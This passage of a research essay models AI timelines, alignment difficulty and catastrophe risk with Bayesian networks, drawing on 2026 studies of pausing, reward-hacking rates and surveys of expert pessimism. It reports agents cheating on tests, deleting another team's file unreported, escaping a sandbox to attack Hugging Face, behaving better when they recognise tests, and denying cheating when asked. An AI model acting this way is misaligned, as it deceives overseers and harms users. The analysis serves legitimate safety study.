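After seeing the loss data, the undecided reader gives T a probability of 65% and C 15.7%. If she then becomes certain that human-level AI will come late, her new estimate of C depends on what she learns about the cause.

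| What she learns | P(S) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning suffices, but regulation delayed it | 1 | 9.8% |
| Regulation caused the delay, and S is as uncertain as before | 0.75 | 9.2% |
| AI will come late, for an unknown reason | 0.43 | 8.3% |
| Deep learning does not suffice | 0 | 7.2% |

Her timeline changes by the same amount in every row, but her risk estimate falls by 5.9 points in the first row and 8.5 in the last. The drop is larger in the last row because she expects alignment to be harder with present methods, and only that row rules those methods out. The reader with the opposite view of alignment starts at 13.0%. Her estimate falls to 7.2% if regulation delayed a method that works, but only to 9.8% if the method failed.

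*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It gives several reasons to expect a lower risk of AI takeover in the later ones. Some are direct effects of time, such as advances in science and philosophy and growth in the number of people working on safety. The effective altruism community, which supports much of the safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Ten more years at those rates would make it between 2.6 and 9 times as large.

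Another of its reasons depends on why AI is late. If each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AI will arrive later and also advance more slowly once it automates its own research. Slow progress at that stage gives institutions warning and lets developers use weaker, trusted systems to monitor stronger ones. The difficulty of improvement is therefore a common cause of late arrival and lower risk. A regulatory delay also provides extra years, but it isn't evidence that improvement is difficult, so it should reassure people less. However, Forethought shares Byrnes's worry that a delay could end with AI being built by a different method that is harder to align.

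The way developers slow down matters too. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe if none has happened yet, as

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−Q)

Here h is the state risk of running the current system, k is the step risk for each unit of capability gained, and v is the speed of progress. Q is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. Slower progress leaves the total step risk unchanged, since developers still take every step, but adds months of state risk. Slowing down therefore reduces total risk only if something useful, such as growth in Q, happens in the extra time.

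Gan's scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outdoes top experts at nearly all mental work. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgements that, at full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a loss of human control. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the computing power for AI research so that the period lasts 30 months raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, while a 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points. The early pause helps because computing power keeps growing during it and developers afterwards spend less time at each dangerous level. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after about month 13, when the system that developers keep running is already dangerous. The benefit of the early pause also depends on assuming that faster steps are no more dangerous than slow ones.

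### Whether late safety research is worth more

Extra years before human-level AI may be worth little if most useful safety research has to wait for the system itself. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calls the gain from having the system a "safety windfall". Researchers who could previously study only its forerunners can then test the system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom assumes that once the system exists, safety progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about a year, back at its earlier pace for several years, and very slow from then on. For many settings of the model, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

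That recommendation also reflects which harms Bostrom counts. The model concerns the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the result as a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The windfall is a separate claim, and someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe can accept it. McAleese made a milder version of that claim, that alignment work becomes more relevant as researchers grow surer which methods the first superintelligence will use.

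In the running example, a windfall would mean that a late arrival reduces the danger less when alignment is hard. If the chance of catastrophe with a late arrival and hard alignment is 0.25 instead of 0.15, the neighbour who is sure of S puts C at 15.8% for a late arrival and still at 20% for an early one. The direct link shrinks from 10.2 percentage points to 4.2. The length of the pause after the system exists would then matter more than the arrival date, and the basic network has no variable for that pause.

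Gan tests how far this argument goes within the 18-month scenario. A short pause is worth

m × A − w

for each month it lasts. In this formula, m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start, with the usual amount of safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. (A total hazard of 1.386 corresponds to the 75% risk, since 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75.) The value falls as the months pass, because less danger remains to be prevented and the current system grows more dangerous to keep running. It turns negative at about month 16.

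These figures assume that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its results carry over fully to stronger systems. Gan then relaxed both assumptions for a 12-month pause in which the computing power for AI research goes to safety:

- If research becomes three times as productive by the end, starting the pause immediately is still best.
- If half of early knowledge stops being useful by the end, the best start is month 2, with almost no gain over starting at once.
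- If both are true, the best start is month 9. The pause then cuts the risk from 75% to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate start.

So even when late research has both advantages, waiting for it gains only 3 points. Gan's scenario starts when AI can already automate software engineering, so even its earliest research uses very advanced systems. The result is a reason not to put off safety work once such systems exist, but it does not show that work done ten years earlier would be nearly as useful. Over that longer span, Bostrom's argument does weaken the direct link.

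Researchers also get the windfall only if development pauses. Bostrom thinks company leaders or governments may have more control over whether to pause at the end than over the earlier pace, which competition largely determines. But if AI comes early because companies are racing, the same rivalry makes them less likely to pause. Researchers would then lose the months that Bostrom considers most valuable, and the direct link would regain much of its strength.

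## Cheating rates among AI models of the same period: news about alignment but not timelines

Most of the evidence so far has concerned how far deep learning can go or when human-level AI will arrive. Evidence about how today's systems behave can change estimates of H and C while barely changing the estimate of T. Tests of how often AI agents cheat are a good source of such evidence. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and they cheat, or "hack their reward", when they use a loophole to appear successful without doing the job as the user intended.

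### What Gray Swan measured

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on December 1, 2026. It includes cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tasks are ordinary, and the company keeps them private so that they stay out of training data.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says an agent cheats when it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

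| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four downloadable models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

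The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order of the best models is uncertain. The gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The rates also depend heavily on the test, including how its instructions are worded. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one METR test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and found that stricter instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. A score of 0.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model will cheat in other settings, but comparing models on the same 25 scenarios is still informative.

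### Why S does not settle how AI systems behave

All the models in the table are large neural networks trained by broadly the same method. S is a claim about that method, so it is true for all of them or for none. A fact that is the same for every model can't explain why one cheats nearly 80 times as often as another. Something else must also affect how AI systems behave, and the obvious candidate is their developers' choices.

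Developers have plenty of room for such choices. The American standards agency NIST explains that they must design reinforcement learning tasks carefully, or models will learn unintended solutions that still earn a high reward. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability tests. A Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), gives the rates for five models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks and says the institute thinks cheating depends largely on training techniques, including alignment training, and not on capability alone.

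In the tests AISI reported in July, OpenAI's three models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%. By December, OpenAI's newest models had the lowest rates on Gray Swan's test. This reversal is weak evidence because the tasks and models were different, but it is consistent with a cause that can change within months.

The basic network therefore also needs a variable for developers' choices, with arrows to each model's behaviour and to C. Developers' choices affect C because even an easy alignment problem can lead to disaster if a developer doesn't bother to solve it. A reader who had assumed that every leading company would adopt whatever works should raise her estimate of C a little when she sees rates of 50.9% and 62.8%, regardless of what she concludes about H.

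### Updating H without T

The lowest rates are better evidence about H, since they suggest what existing techniques can achieve. Deleting another team's file is far less serious than a catastrophe, but in both cases a system does something its users didn't intend, and there is some evidence that small failures lead to larger ones. According to Faisal, Anthropic reported in August that models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

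Suppose the undecided reader, who has already seen the loss data, now learns that some developers have brought cheating close to zero. She thinks this had a probability of 0.4 if alignment is hard and 0.6 if it isn't, whether or not S is true. For now, she ignores what the highest cheating rates suggest about careless developers.

| Claim | Before the cheating rates | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
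| S, scaling suffices | 0.750 | 0.735 | −0.015 |
| T, early human-level AI | 0.650 | 0.641 | −0.009 |
| H, alignment is hard | 0.550 | 0.449 | −0.101 |
| C, catastrophe | 0.157 | 0.135 | −0.022 |

Her estimate of H falls by ten points and her estimate of T by less than one. T changes only because she thinks alignment is harder if S is true, so a sign that alignment is easy is slight evidence against S. For the reader who thinks alignment is easier if S is true, the same news is slight evidence for S, and her estimate of T rises by 0.9 points.

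The neighbour who is certain of S ignored the loss data, but he can't ignore the cheating rates. They lower his estimate of H from 0.60 to 0.50 and his estimate of C from 18.0% to 15.7%, while T stays at 0.80. His certainty about how far deep learning can go gave him almost no information about whether developers can control the result.

News about cheating could affect T in two other ways. First, cheating inflates the test scores on which people base their forecasts. In the tests by Kouremetis, models passed 41.5% of the time on average under ordinary instructions but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. Anyone who relied on the higher figure should move their forecast of human-level AI somewhat later. The correction is smaller for forecasters who use audited results, such as those from AISI, whose researchers check the runs by hand before publishing.

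The other is that developers may slow down in response. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. A bad cheating result could therefore delay human-level AI slightly, which would partly offset the rise in C. Neither effect justifies changing T much after reading Gray Swan's table.

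### The objection that capable models cheat less

Differences in capability may explain part of the spread. An agent that can't do a job properly has more reason to look for a loophole, and a careless one may delete a file because it didn't check who was using it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has the highest rate, is from a line of smaller and cheaper models, while some of the leading models have the lowest rates. If capability were the whole explanation, further scaling would reduce cheating without special effort by developers, and a low rate would mostly be a sign of progress towards human-level AI.

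Several results count against such a simple account. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited tasks slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, and that the size of this effect varied widely between models. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 cheated less than GPT-5.4, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than GPT-5.5. On Gray Swan's test, the Gemini 4 models, which came from the same month as the best OpenAI models, had rates from 8.0% to 19.5%. The lowest rate among downloadable models was 16.6%, so at least one downloadable model had a lower rate than at least one Gemini 4 model.

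The ranking also changes with the hazard. In another of Gray Swan's tests, attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting this, although they cheated more than their main rivals. If both results depended on a single scale of capability, the models would rank in roughly the same order on both tests, whereas the order would differ if companies worked harder on different problems.

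Anthropic's improvement is harder to interpret. The cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, but a newer version may be both more capable and better aligned. Separating the two causes would require equally capable versions that differ only in alignment training.

So the objection probably explains some of the spread, and the undecided reader should update a little less because of it. It gives her little reason to change T, because forecasters have much more direct measures of capability, and these screen off whatever a model's cheating rate would otherwise indicate about progress.

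### A low score as a collider

More troublingly, a model might get a low cheating score because it recognises the test. The score is then a collider, a common effect of the model's honesty (its tendency not to cheat even when nobody is checking) and its ability to recognise tests.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being honest and, independently, a 50% chance of recognising tests. The chance of a low score depends on both:

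| | Recognises tests | Does not recognise tests |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Not honest | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The four combinations are equally likely, so the probability that the model is honest, given a low score, is

(0.95 + 0.90) / (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.20) = 0.65

If the reader then learns that the model recognises tests, only the left-hand column remains, and the probability falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54. If she instead learns that it doesn't recognise tests, the probability rises to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20) = 0.82. Before she saw the score, neither discovery would have changed her estimate of the model's honesty.

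In the same table, a high score is much more informative than a low one. It lowers the probability of honesty from 0.50 to 0.13, because few honest models would cheat often. The rates of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are therefore stronger evidence of a problem than GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is evidence against one. However, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may also behave badly because it recognises a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. A high score would then exaggerate how badly the model behaves in real use.

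Asking the model doesn't reliably show which explanation is right. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models in AISI's tests would not admit to cheating when asked. Another possible explanation, besides honesty and recognising the test, is that companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether this has happened. Keeping the scenarios private, as Gray Swan does, makes such training less likely but doesn't stop a model from recognising a new test.

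### How progress in capability changes the meaning of an old score

Li and colleagues asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. All 12 scored well above chance, and at each of the three companies whose closed models were compared, the newest model did best. The study measured what models can do when asked. It did not investigate whether they think about being tested when no one prompts them to, or whether they act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models are better at recognizing tests.

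A model that recognises a test may not mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports internal signs that six downloadable models distinguished tests from ordinary conversations, though the models rarely wrote about it. The paper also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it suspected a test. If the model had not mentioned its suspicion, the evaluator would have had less reason to decline, but the silence would not have shown that the model was unaware of the test.

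If more capable models are more likely to recognise tests, the same low cheating score is weaker evidence of honesty for a more capable model. In the example, a low score raises the probability of honesty to 0.78 for a model with a 10% chance of recognising tests, but only to 0.56 for one with a 90% chance. A developer whose models become more capable each year but keep the same low score would have weaker evidence of their honesty each year.

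These figures assume that a dishonest model usually behaves well when it recognises a test, but researchers disagree about whether this is true. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a Microsoft Research study, found that awareness of a test significantly affects how safely models behave, though the effect varies between models. Bharadwaj summarises work by AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire in which newer downloadable models mentioned tests more often, which inflated their measured safety. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did, and evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

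The disagreement affects the calculation considerably. If recognition raised a dishonest model's chance of a low score from 0.20 to only 0.30, instead of to 0.80, a low score would raise the probability of honesty to 0.79. Learning that the model recognises tests would then lower it only to 0.76. So to dismiss a low score, a critic needs evidence that recognition changes the behaviour in question, not just that models can recognise tests. The existing studies mostly concern different models and kinds of behaviour from Gray Swan's.

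News about capability can now change H by a path that avoids S. The path runs from capability to recognition, then to the score, and then to honesty and alignment difficulty. Because the score is a collider, the path is open only for someone who has seen the score.

Suppose the undecided reader had thought it 50% likely that the best models recognised Gray Swan's scenarios, and then learns that they did. For models that recognise tests, she gives cheating rates near zero a probability of 0.50 if alignment is hard and 0.55 if it isn't. (Her earlier figures of 0.4 and 0.6 were the averages of these and her figures for models that don't recognise tests, 0.30 and 0.65.) Her estimate that alignment is hard (H) goes back up from 0.45 to 0.53, and her estimate of C goes from 13.5% to 15.1%. The neighbour also has to reverse most of his update, however sure he is of S.

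These two people have only lost some of their reasons for believing that capable AI is easy to align. An observer might conclude that they think it is harder to align, but they need not think so. A third person who had never relied on test scores would have no such reasons to lose.

### Evidence from outside the test

Records of real use avoid part of this problem, because there is no test for a model to recognise and cheat less on. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports by users of misbehaving agents, and an AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they don't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. They show that users complain of such behaviour outside tests, but not whether GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less in an office than Grok 4.7.

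*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% among those with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. A low rate for a single agent is therefore weak evidence about H for a company that plans to run hundreds of agents together, even if that agent never suspected a test.

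## The dispute over a "general factor of doom"

The undecided reader raises several estimates at once because they all depend on S. Another person might raise the same estimates because she feels gloomy about AI and gives a gloomy answer to every question about it. An observer who saw only the final numbers could not tell these two people apart.

In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) suspects that gloom explains many of people's opinions about AI risk. He got the idea from a 2019 survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage from climate change and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). Heninger thought this was backwards, since these experts should see the greatest need for another strategy. He guessed that each expert has a general sense of doom about the climate and uses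 it to answer questions about damage, policy and geoengineering. He thinks people should instead answer specific questions separately, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimate the overall risk.

He proposes finding out which method people use by asking many questions that all concern doom but have no obvious connection. His climate examples include how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming, how many people a 50-centimetre rise in sea level would displace, and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. If experts who gave gloomy answers to one question also gave gloomy answers to the others, that would be evidence of a general factor.

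For AI, Heninger lists nine questions, from how soon AGI will arrive to how hard it would be to enforce limits on AI research. He has a vague impression that many people's answers are correlated, but says he has no good evidence for it. He checked three pairs of questions in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers and saw no correlation. One pair was the chance of extinction through loss of control and the chance of human-level AI within ten years. The respondents were not safety researchers, however, and he couldn't tell whether they had several detailed models of the future or none. He accepts that some pairs of answers should be correlated, but would be surprised if all nine were.

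### The replies

Most replies on LessWrong defended at least some of the correlations. In the comments on *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that arrival dates, takeoff speed and the risk of catastrophe should be heavily correlated, and that he was surprised people's views on them weren't more correlated. Takeoff is the progression from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Early arrival leaves less time to prepare, and fast takeoff leaves less time to react and correct mistakes.

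Kokotajlo also thinks that early arrival and fast takeoff go together. Heninger had cited Paul Christiano for the opposite view, that a slow takeoff brings human-level AI sooner because weaker AI already speeds up research. Kokotajlo accepts this effect but thinks a common cause outweighs it. The easier human-level AI is to build, the sooner it will arrive and the faster progress will pass through the later stages.

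These two claims are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose human-level AI is as likely to be easy to build as hard, and takeoff has an 80% chance of being fast if it is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. The probability of an early arrival is:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to build | 70% | 90% |
| Hard to build | 10% | 30% |

At either level of difficulty, a slow takeoff makes an early arrival 20 points more likely. But someone who learns only that takeoff will be fast should infer that AI is probably easy to build. Her probability of an early arrival is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%, compared with 42% if she learns that takeoff will be slow. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

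The alignment researcher Leo Gao replied that his own answers to most of the nine questions are correlated because they come from one underlying model of AI. Many of the questions are different ways of probing that model, and being able to argue about each one separately doesn't make every combination of answers coherent. Heninger had suggested an exercise that would help check this, in which a writer picks the gloomy or the hopeful answer to each question at random and tries to describe a plausible future that fits. If Gao is right, the writer should fail for many of the 512 possible combinations.

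Gao added that a community good at finding the truth should come to agree on all but a few questions. That may be true, but it doesn't explain a correlation across people, which can only appear where their answers differ.

Richard Korzekwa gave the most discriminating reply. He puts substantial credence in the view that AGI is an "attractor state", something that present lines of research will fall into by default with relatively little warning. This one view makes people pessimistic about arrival dates, takeoff speed, the difficulty of alignment, the consequences of failing at the first attempt, and coordination between developers. But Korzekwa listed four other pessimistic opinions that it doesn't explain:

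- Warning shots, meaning smaller AI disasters, will not improve anyone's behaviour at all.
- Somebody will certainly put great resources into building AGI, even against serious efforts to prevent it.
- Narrow AI, which does only a limited range of tasks, hardly matters strategically.
- The cost of computing power will almost certainly keep falling at about its past rate.

If AGI comes suddenly, for example, governments may have no time to coordinate. But some people also believe governments couldn't coordinate however much time they had, which needs a separate argument. Korzekwa thought part of his list could come from a broader view that it is hard to align anything, whether an AI, an institution or a civilisation. He still doubted the overall case for strong correlations. Kokotajlo mostly agreed. He said these four opinions should be only mildly correlated with views on arrival dates and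 takeoff, and that measuring the actual correlation would help show how biased people are.

The commenter Ape in the coat proposed a different common cause, the solution a person prefers. Climate experts who want to cut emissions treat every expected harm as a reason for cuts, and they see geoengineering as a rival to those cuts. Similarly, people who hope that researchers will solve alignment may be pessimistic about regulation. Another commenter noted that the climate survey measured opposition to geoengineering, which is different from thinking that it won't work. An expert who fears that geoengineering would give governments an excuse to keep emitting has a specific reason to oppose it, so the survey is weak evidence for a general factor.

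### Which questions S could link

The table shows how the answer to each of Heninger's nine questions would change if S were true and, separately, if human-level AI were easy to build, meaning that it needs few new ideas and little computing power. The S column relies on Byrnes's forecast that any successor to language models would take off quickly and need little computing power.

| Question | Gao's answer | If S is true | If human-level AI is easy to build |
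|---|---|---|---|
| How soon will AGI arrive? | Probably soon | Sooner | Sooner |
| How fast will takeoff be? | Fast | Slower | Faster |
| How fragile are good values? | Fragile | No link | No link |
| How hard is it to teach an AI values? | Not hard | Disputed | No clear link |
| How hard is it to make an AGI accept correction? | Hard | Disputed | No clear link |
| Will simple alignment failures come before catastrophic ones? | Yes | More likely | Less likely |
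| How likely is extinction if nobody solves alignment? | Over 90% | No clear link | More likely |
| How hard is it to design good rules for AI research? | Fairly easy | Easier | Harder |
| How hard is it to enforce such rules? | Hard | Easier | Harder |

If S is true, AGI comes sooner, which is worrying. But takeoff is also slower, simple failures give some warning, and governments can enforce rules by watching a few large data centres, all of which is reassuring. If people disagreed only about S, those who expected AGI soonest should therefore be the least worried about enforcement, so S cannot explain why some people are pessimistic about all of these questions.

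Ease of building, which is close to Korzekwa's attractor state, explains more of it by making six of the nine answers more worrying. Neither variable is related to the fragility of good values, which Heninger describes as whether two similar ethical systems are similarly good. A strong correlation between answers about fragility and arrival dates would therefore be some of the best evidence for his hypothesis.

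Gao says that teaching values to an AI is easy, which someone answering only from a gloomy mood would be unlikely to say. But Gao offsets two other hopeful answers with gloomy remarks, saying that simple failures already happen but won't change people's minds enough, and that good rules are easy to design but hard to enforce. These remarks could come from a detailed model or from a habit of finding the bad side of good news.

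### Correlation across people and dependence within one person

Heninger's impression is that people who give a gloomier answer to one question tend to give a gloomier answer to another. This correlation across people neither implies nor follows from the dependence Kokotajlo was mainly arguing for, which is within one person's beliefs, where learning the answer to one question should change that person's estimate for another.

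The neighbour who is certain of S gives early human-level AI (T) a probability of 0.80 and hard alignment (H) 0.60. A sceptic who is certain that S is false gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The person with the higher estimate for T also has the higher estimate for H. But neither would change his estimate for H on learning that human-level AI will come early, because each is already certain about S.

The next four people show the reverse. They differ in their credence in S and in whether they think present methods make alignment harder or easier.

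| Credence in S | Present methods make alignment | T | H | H on learning that AI comes early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Harder | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | Easier | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | Harder | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | Easier | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

T and H are uncorrelated among these people, since those with a T of 0.65 have the same average H as those with a T of 0.35. But each of them would revise H after learning T.

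Two formulas show why the results can differ so much. They apply when S is the only link between T and H. Within one person's beliefs, the strength of the dependence is

P(T and H) − P(T) P(H) = P(S) × [1 − P(S)] × (sensitivity of T) × (sensitivity of H)

For the undecided reader before the loss data, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.03. If everyone has the same sensitivities, the covariance of T and H across people (an average measure of how far their answers vary together) is

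(variance of people's credences in S) × (sensitivity of T) × (sensitivity of H)

The last two factors are the same in both formulas. The rest of the first formula measures how unsure one person is about S, while the rest of the second measures how much people disagree about it. If some people in a field were certain of S and the rest were certain it was false, there would be a strong correlation across the field but no dependence in any one person's beliefs. If everyone had a credence of 0.5 in S, each person's beliefs would show dependence, but there would be no correlation to observe.

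Psychologists have met the same problem with real data. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) note in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that people with a higher childhood IQ tend to drink more as adults, although drinking does not raise anyone's intelligence. They also describe simulations in which each person varied over time along two, three or four dimensions, yet a single-factor model could adequately fit the differences between people. So finding one factor of doom in a survey would not show that any respondent answers from one mood.

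*Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* gives another example, from research by Fisher and colleagues. More fearful people also avoided more situations, but when the researchers followed individuals, some showed no such link, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

Political opinions are more comparable to opinions about AI. Brandt and Morgan (2021), in *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems*, used surveys that questioned the same Dutch and American respondents repeatedly over periods from six months to ten years. Correlations between people were larger than correlations within a person over time, and some had the opposite sign. If opinions about AI behave similarly, a survey that questions each person once will overstate how closely most people's own beliefs are connected.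 But changes over time are also only a rough guide to dependence, since separate pieces of news can change two beliefs in the same month.

### What the surveys have found

Heninger wanted a survey that asked safety researchers many questions about doom. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a similar survey, although most of the 111 AI experts surveyed were academics outside AI safety. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

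Field identifies two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation, and want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field's diagram of the clusters joins two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25 and statistically significant at the 5% level. This is a low bar, because at a correlation of 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

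The diagram also links these beliefs to timelines, but Field asked when people *should* build AGI. Anyone who thinks AI is dangerous has a reason to want it later, so this link isn't evidence for or against Kokotajlo's claim that an early arrival and a high risk go together.

One of the nine statements, that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, is nearly the same as S. The table shows average agreement with it and with three others.

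| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers, the group most inclined to believe S, are also by far the most worried. The basic network predicts this if most people think, like the undecided reader, that S raises the risk. But only seven safety researchers seem to have answered, since every one of their averages is a whole number of sevenths. Most had also been through the same fellowship in Cambridge, so they may agree because they had the same teachers and reading.

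Correlations between individual answers would be more informative than group averages. Field's appendix on correlations plots them for only two statements, one about AGI being too far away and one about whether AIs may deserve moral concern. The belief about existing paradigms is also missing from the diagram of clusters. Its correlations could still be strong, because the diagram also omits the belief that AGI is too far away, which Field describes as highly correlated with others.

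A rough calculation from the group averages gives a correlation of about −0.13 between believing that existing paradigms suffice and believing that the risks are overstated, assuming answers are unrelated within each group. That is too weak to appear in Field's diagram. Any stronger correlation would have to come from differences within the groups.

A single mood explains the last row of the table poorly. The groups differ by less than 0.4 on spontaneous drives for self-preservation, compared with 1.7 or more on whether the risks are overstated, even though such drives are as gloomy a prospect as any in the survey.

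Field's own explanation is that sceptics often don't know the arguments. Of the participants familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject. Field gave each participant one of four short texts at random, including one that avoided the subject of catastrophe. None clearly changed people's opinions, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of it might do.

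More recent surveys have asked about predicted dates and risk together. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a meeting on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. People who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, and with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to −0.5. The correlation is much weaker than Kokotajlo thinks it should be, and much weaker than it would be if people's answers mostly reflected a general mood.

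The correlation may be stronger in a wider population. People probably go to such a meeting either because they expect AI soon or because they think it very dangerous, which makes attendance a collider. Those who expect AI soon have a reason to attend even if their risk estimates aren't extreme, so the link between early dates and high risk is weaker among attendees.

A larger survey cannot settle the matter, because its published analysis doesn't compare respondents' timelines with their risk estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the responses of 421 people who forecast AI progress for 2025. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The share holding both views could therefore be anywhere from a quarter to a half, and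 would be about 38% if the views were independent.

Epoch AI found that people who gave earlier dates expected faster progress on benchmarks. But someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still give a late date if they doubt that benchmark scores measure progress towards human-level AI. In the network, such a person gives the evidence a high probability whether or not S is true.

### Asking people to suppose that S is true

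A survey could distinguish between these explanations by asking each person for more than her final estimates. It would first ask how likely she thinks S is, then ask for her estimates of T, H and C assuming S is true, and again assuming S is false.

Political psychologists already use a similar method. In *How we connect our political beliefs*, Grossmann (2022) interviewed psychologist Mark Brandt about a task in which people imagine holding one opinion, such as support for higher taxes, and rate how likely they would then be to hold another. Participants rate every pair from a list of opinions, which takes 70 to 100 questions. A person tends to take similar positions on opinions she rates as connected, so the ratings measure something real. Brandt admits that they probably mix a person's own reasoning with what she has seen other people believe. Someone who reads a lot about AI risk might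 likewise connect early dates with catastrophe only because she has often seen the two together.

An example with four invented people shows what the questions about S would add.

| | P(S) | T if S | T if not S | H if S | H if not S | T overall | H overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
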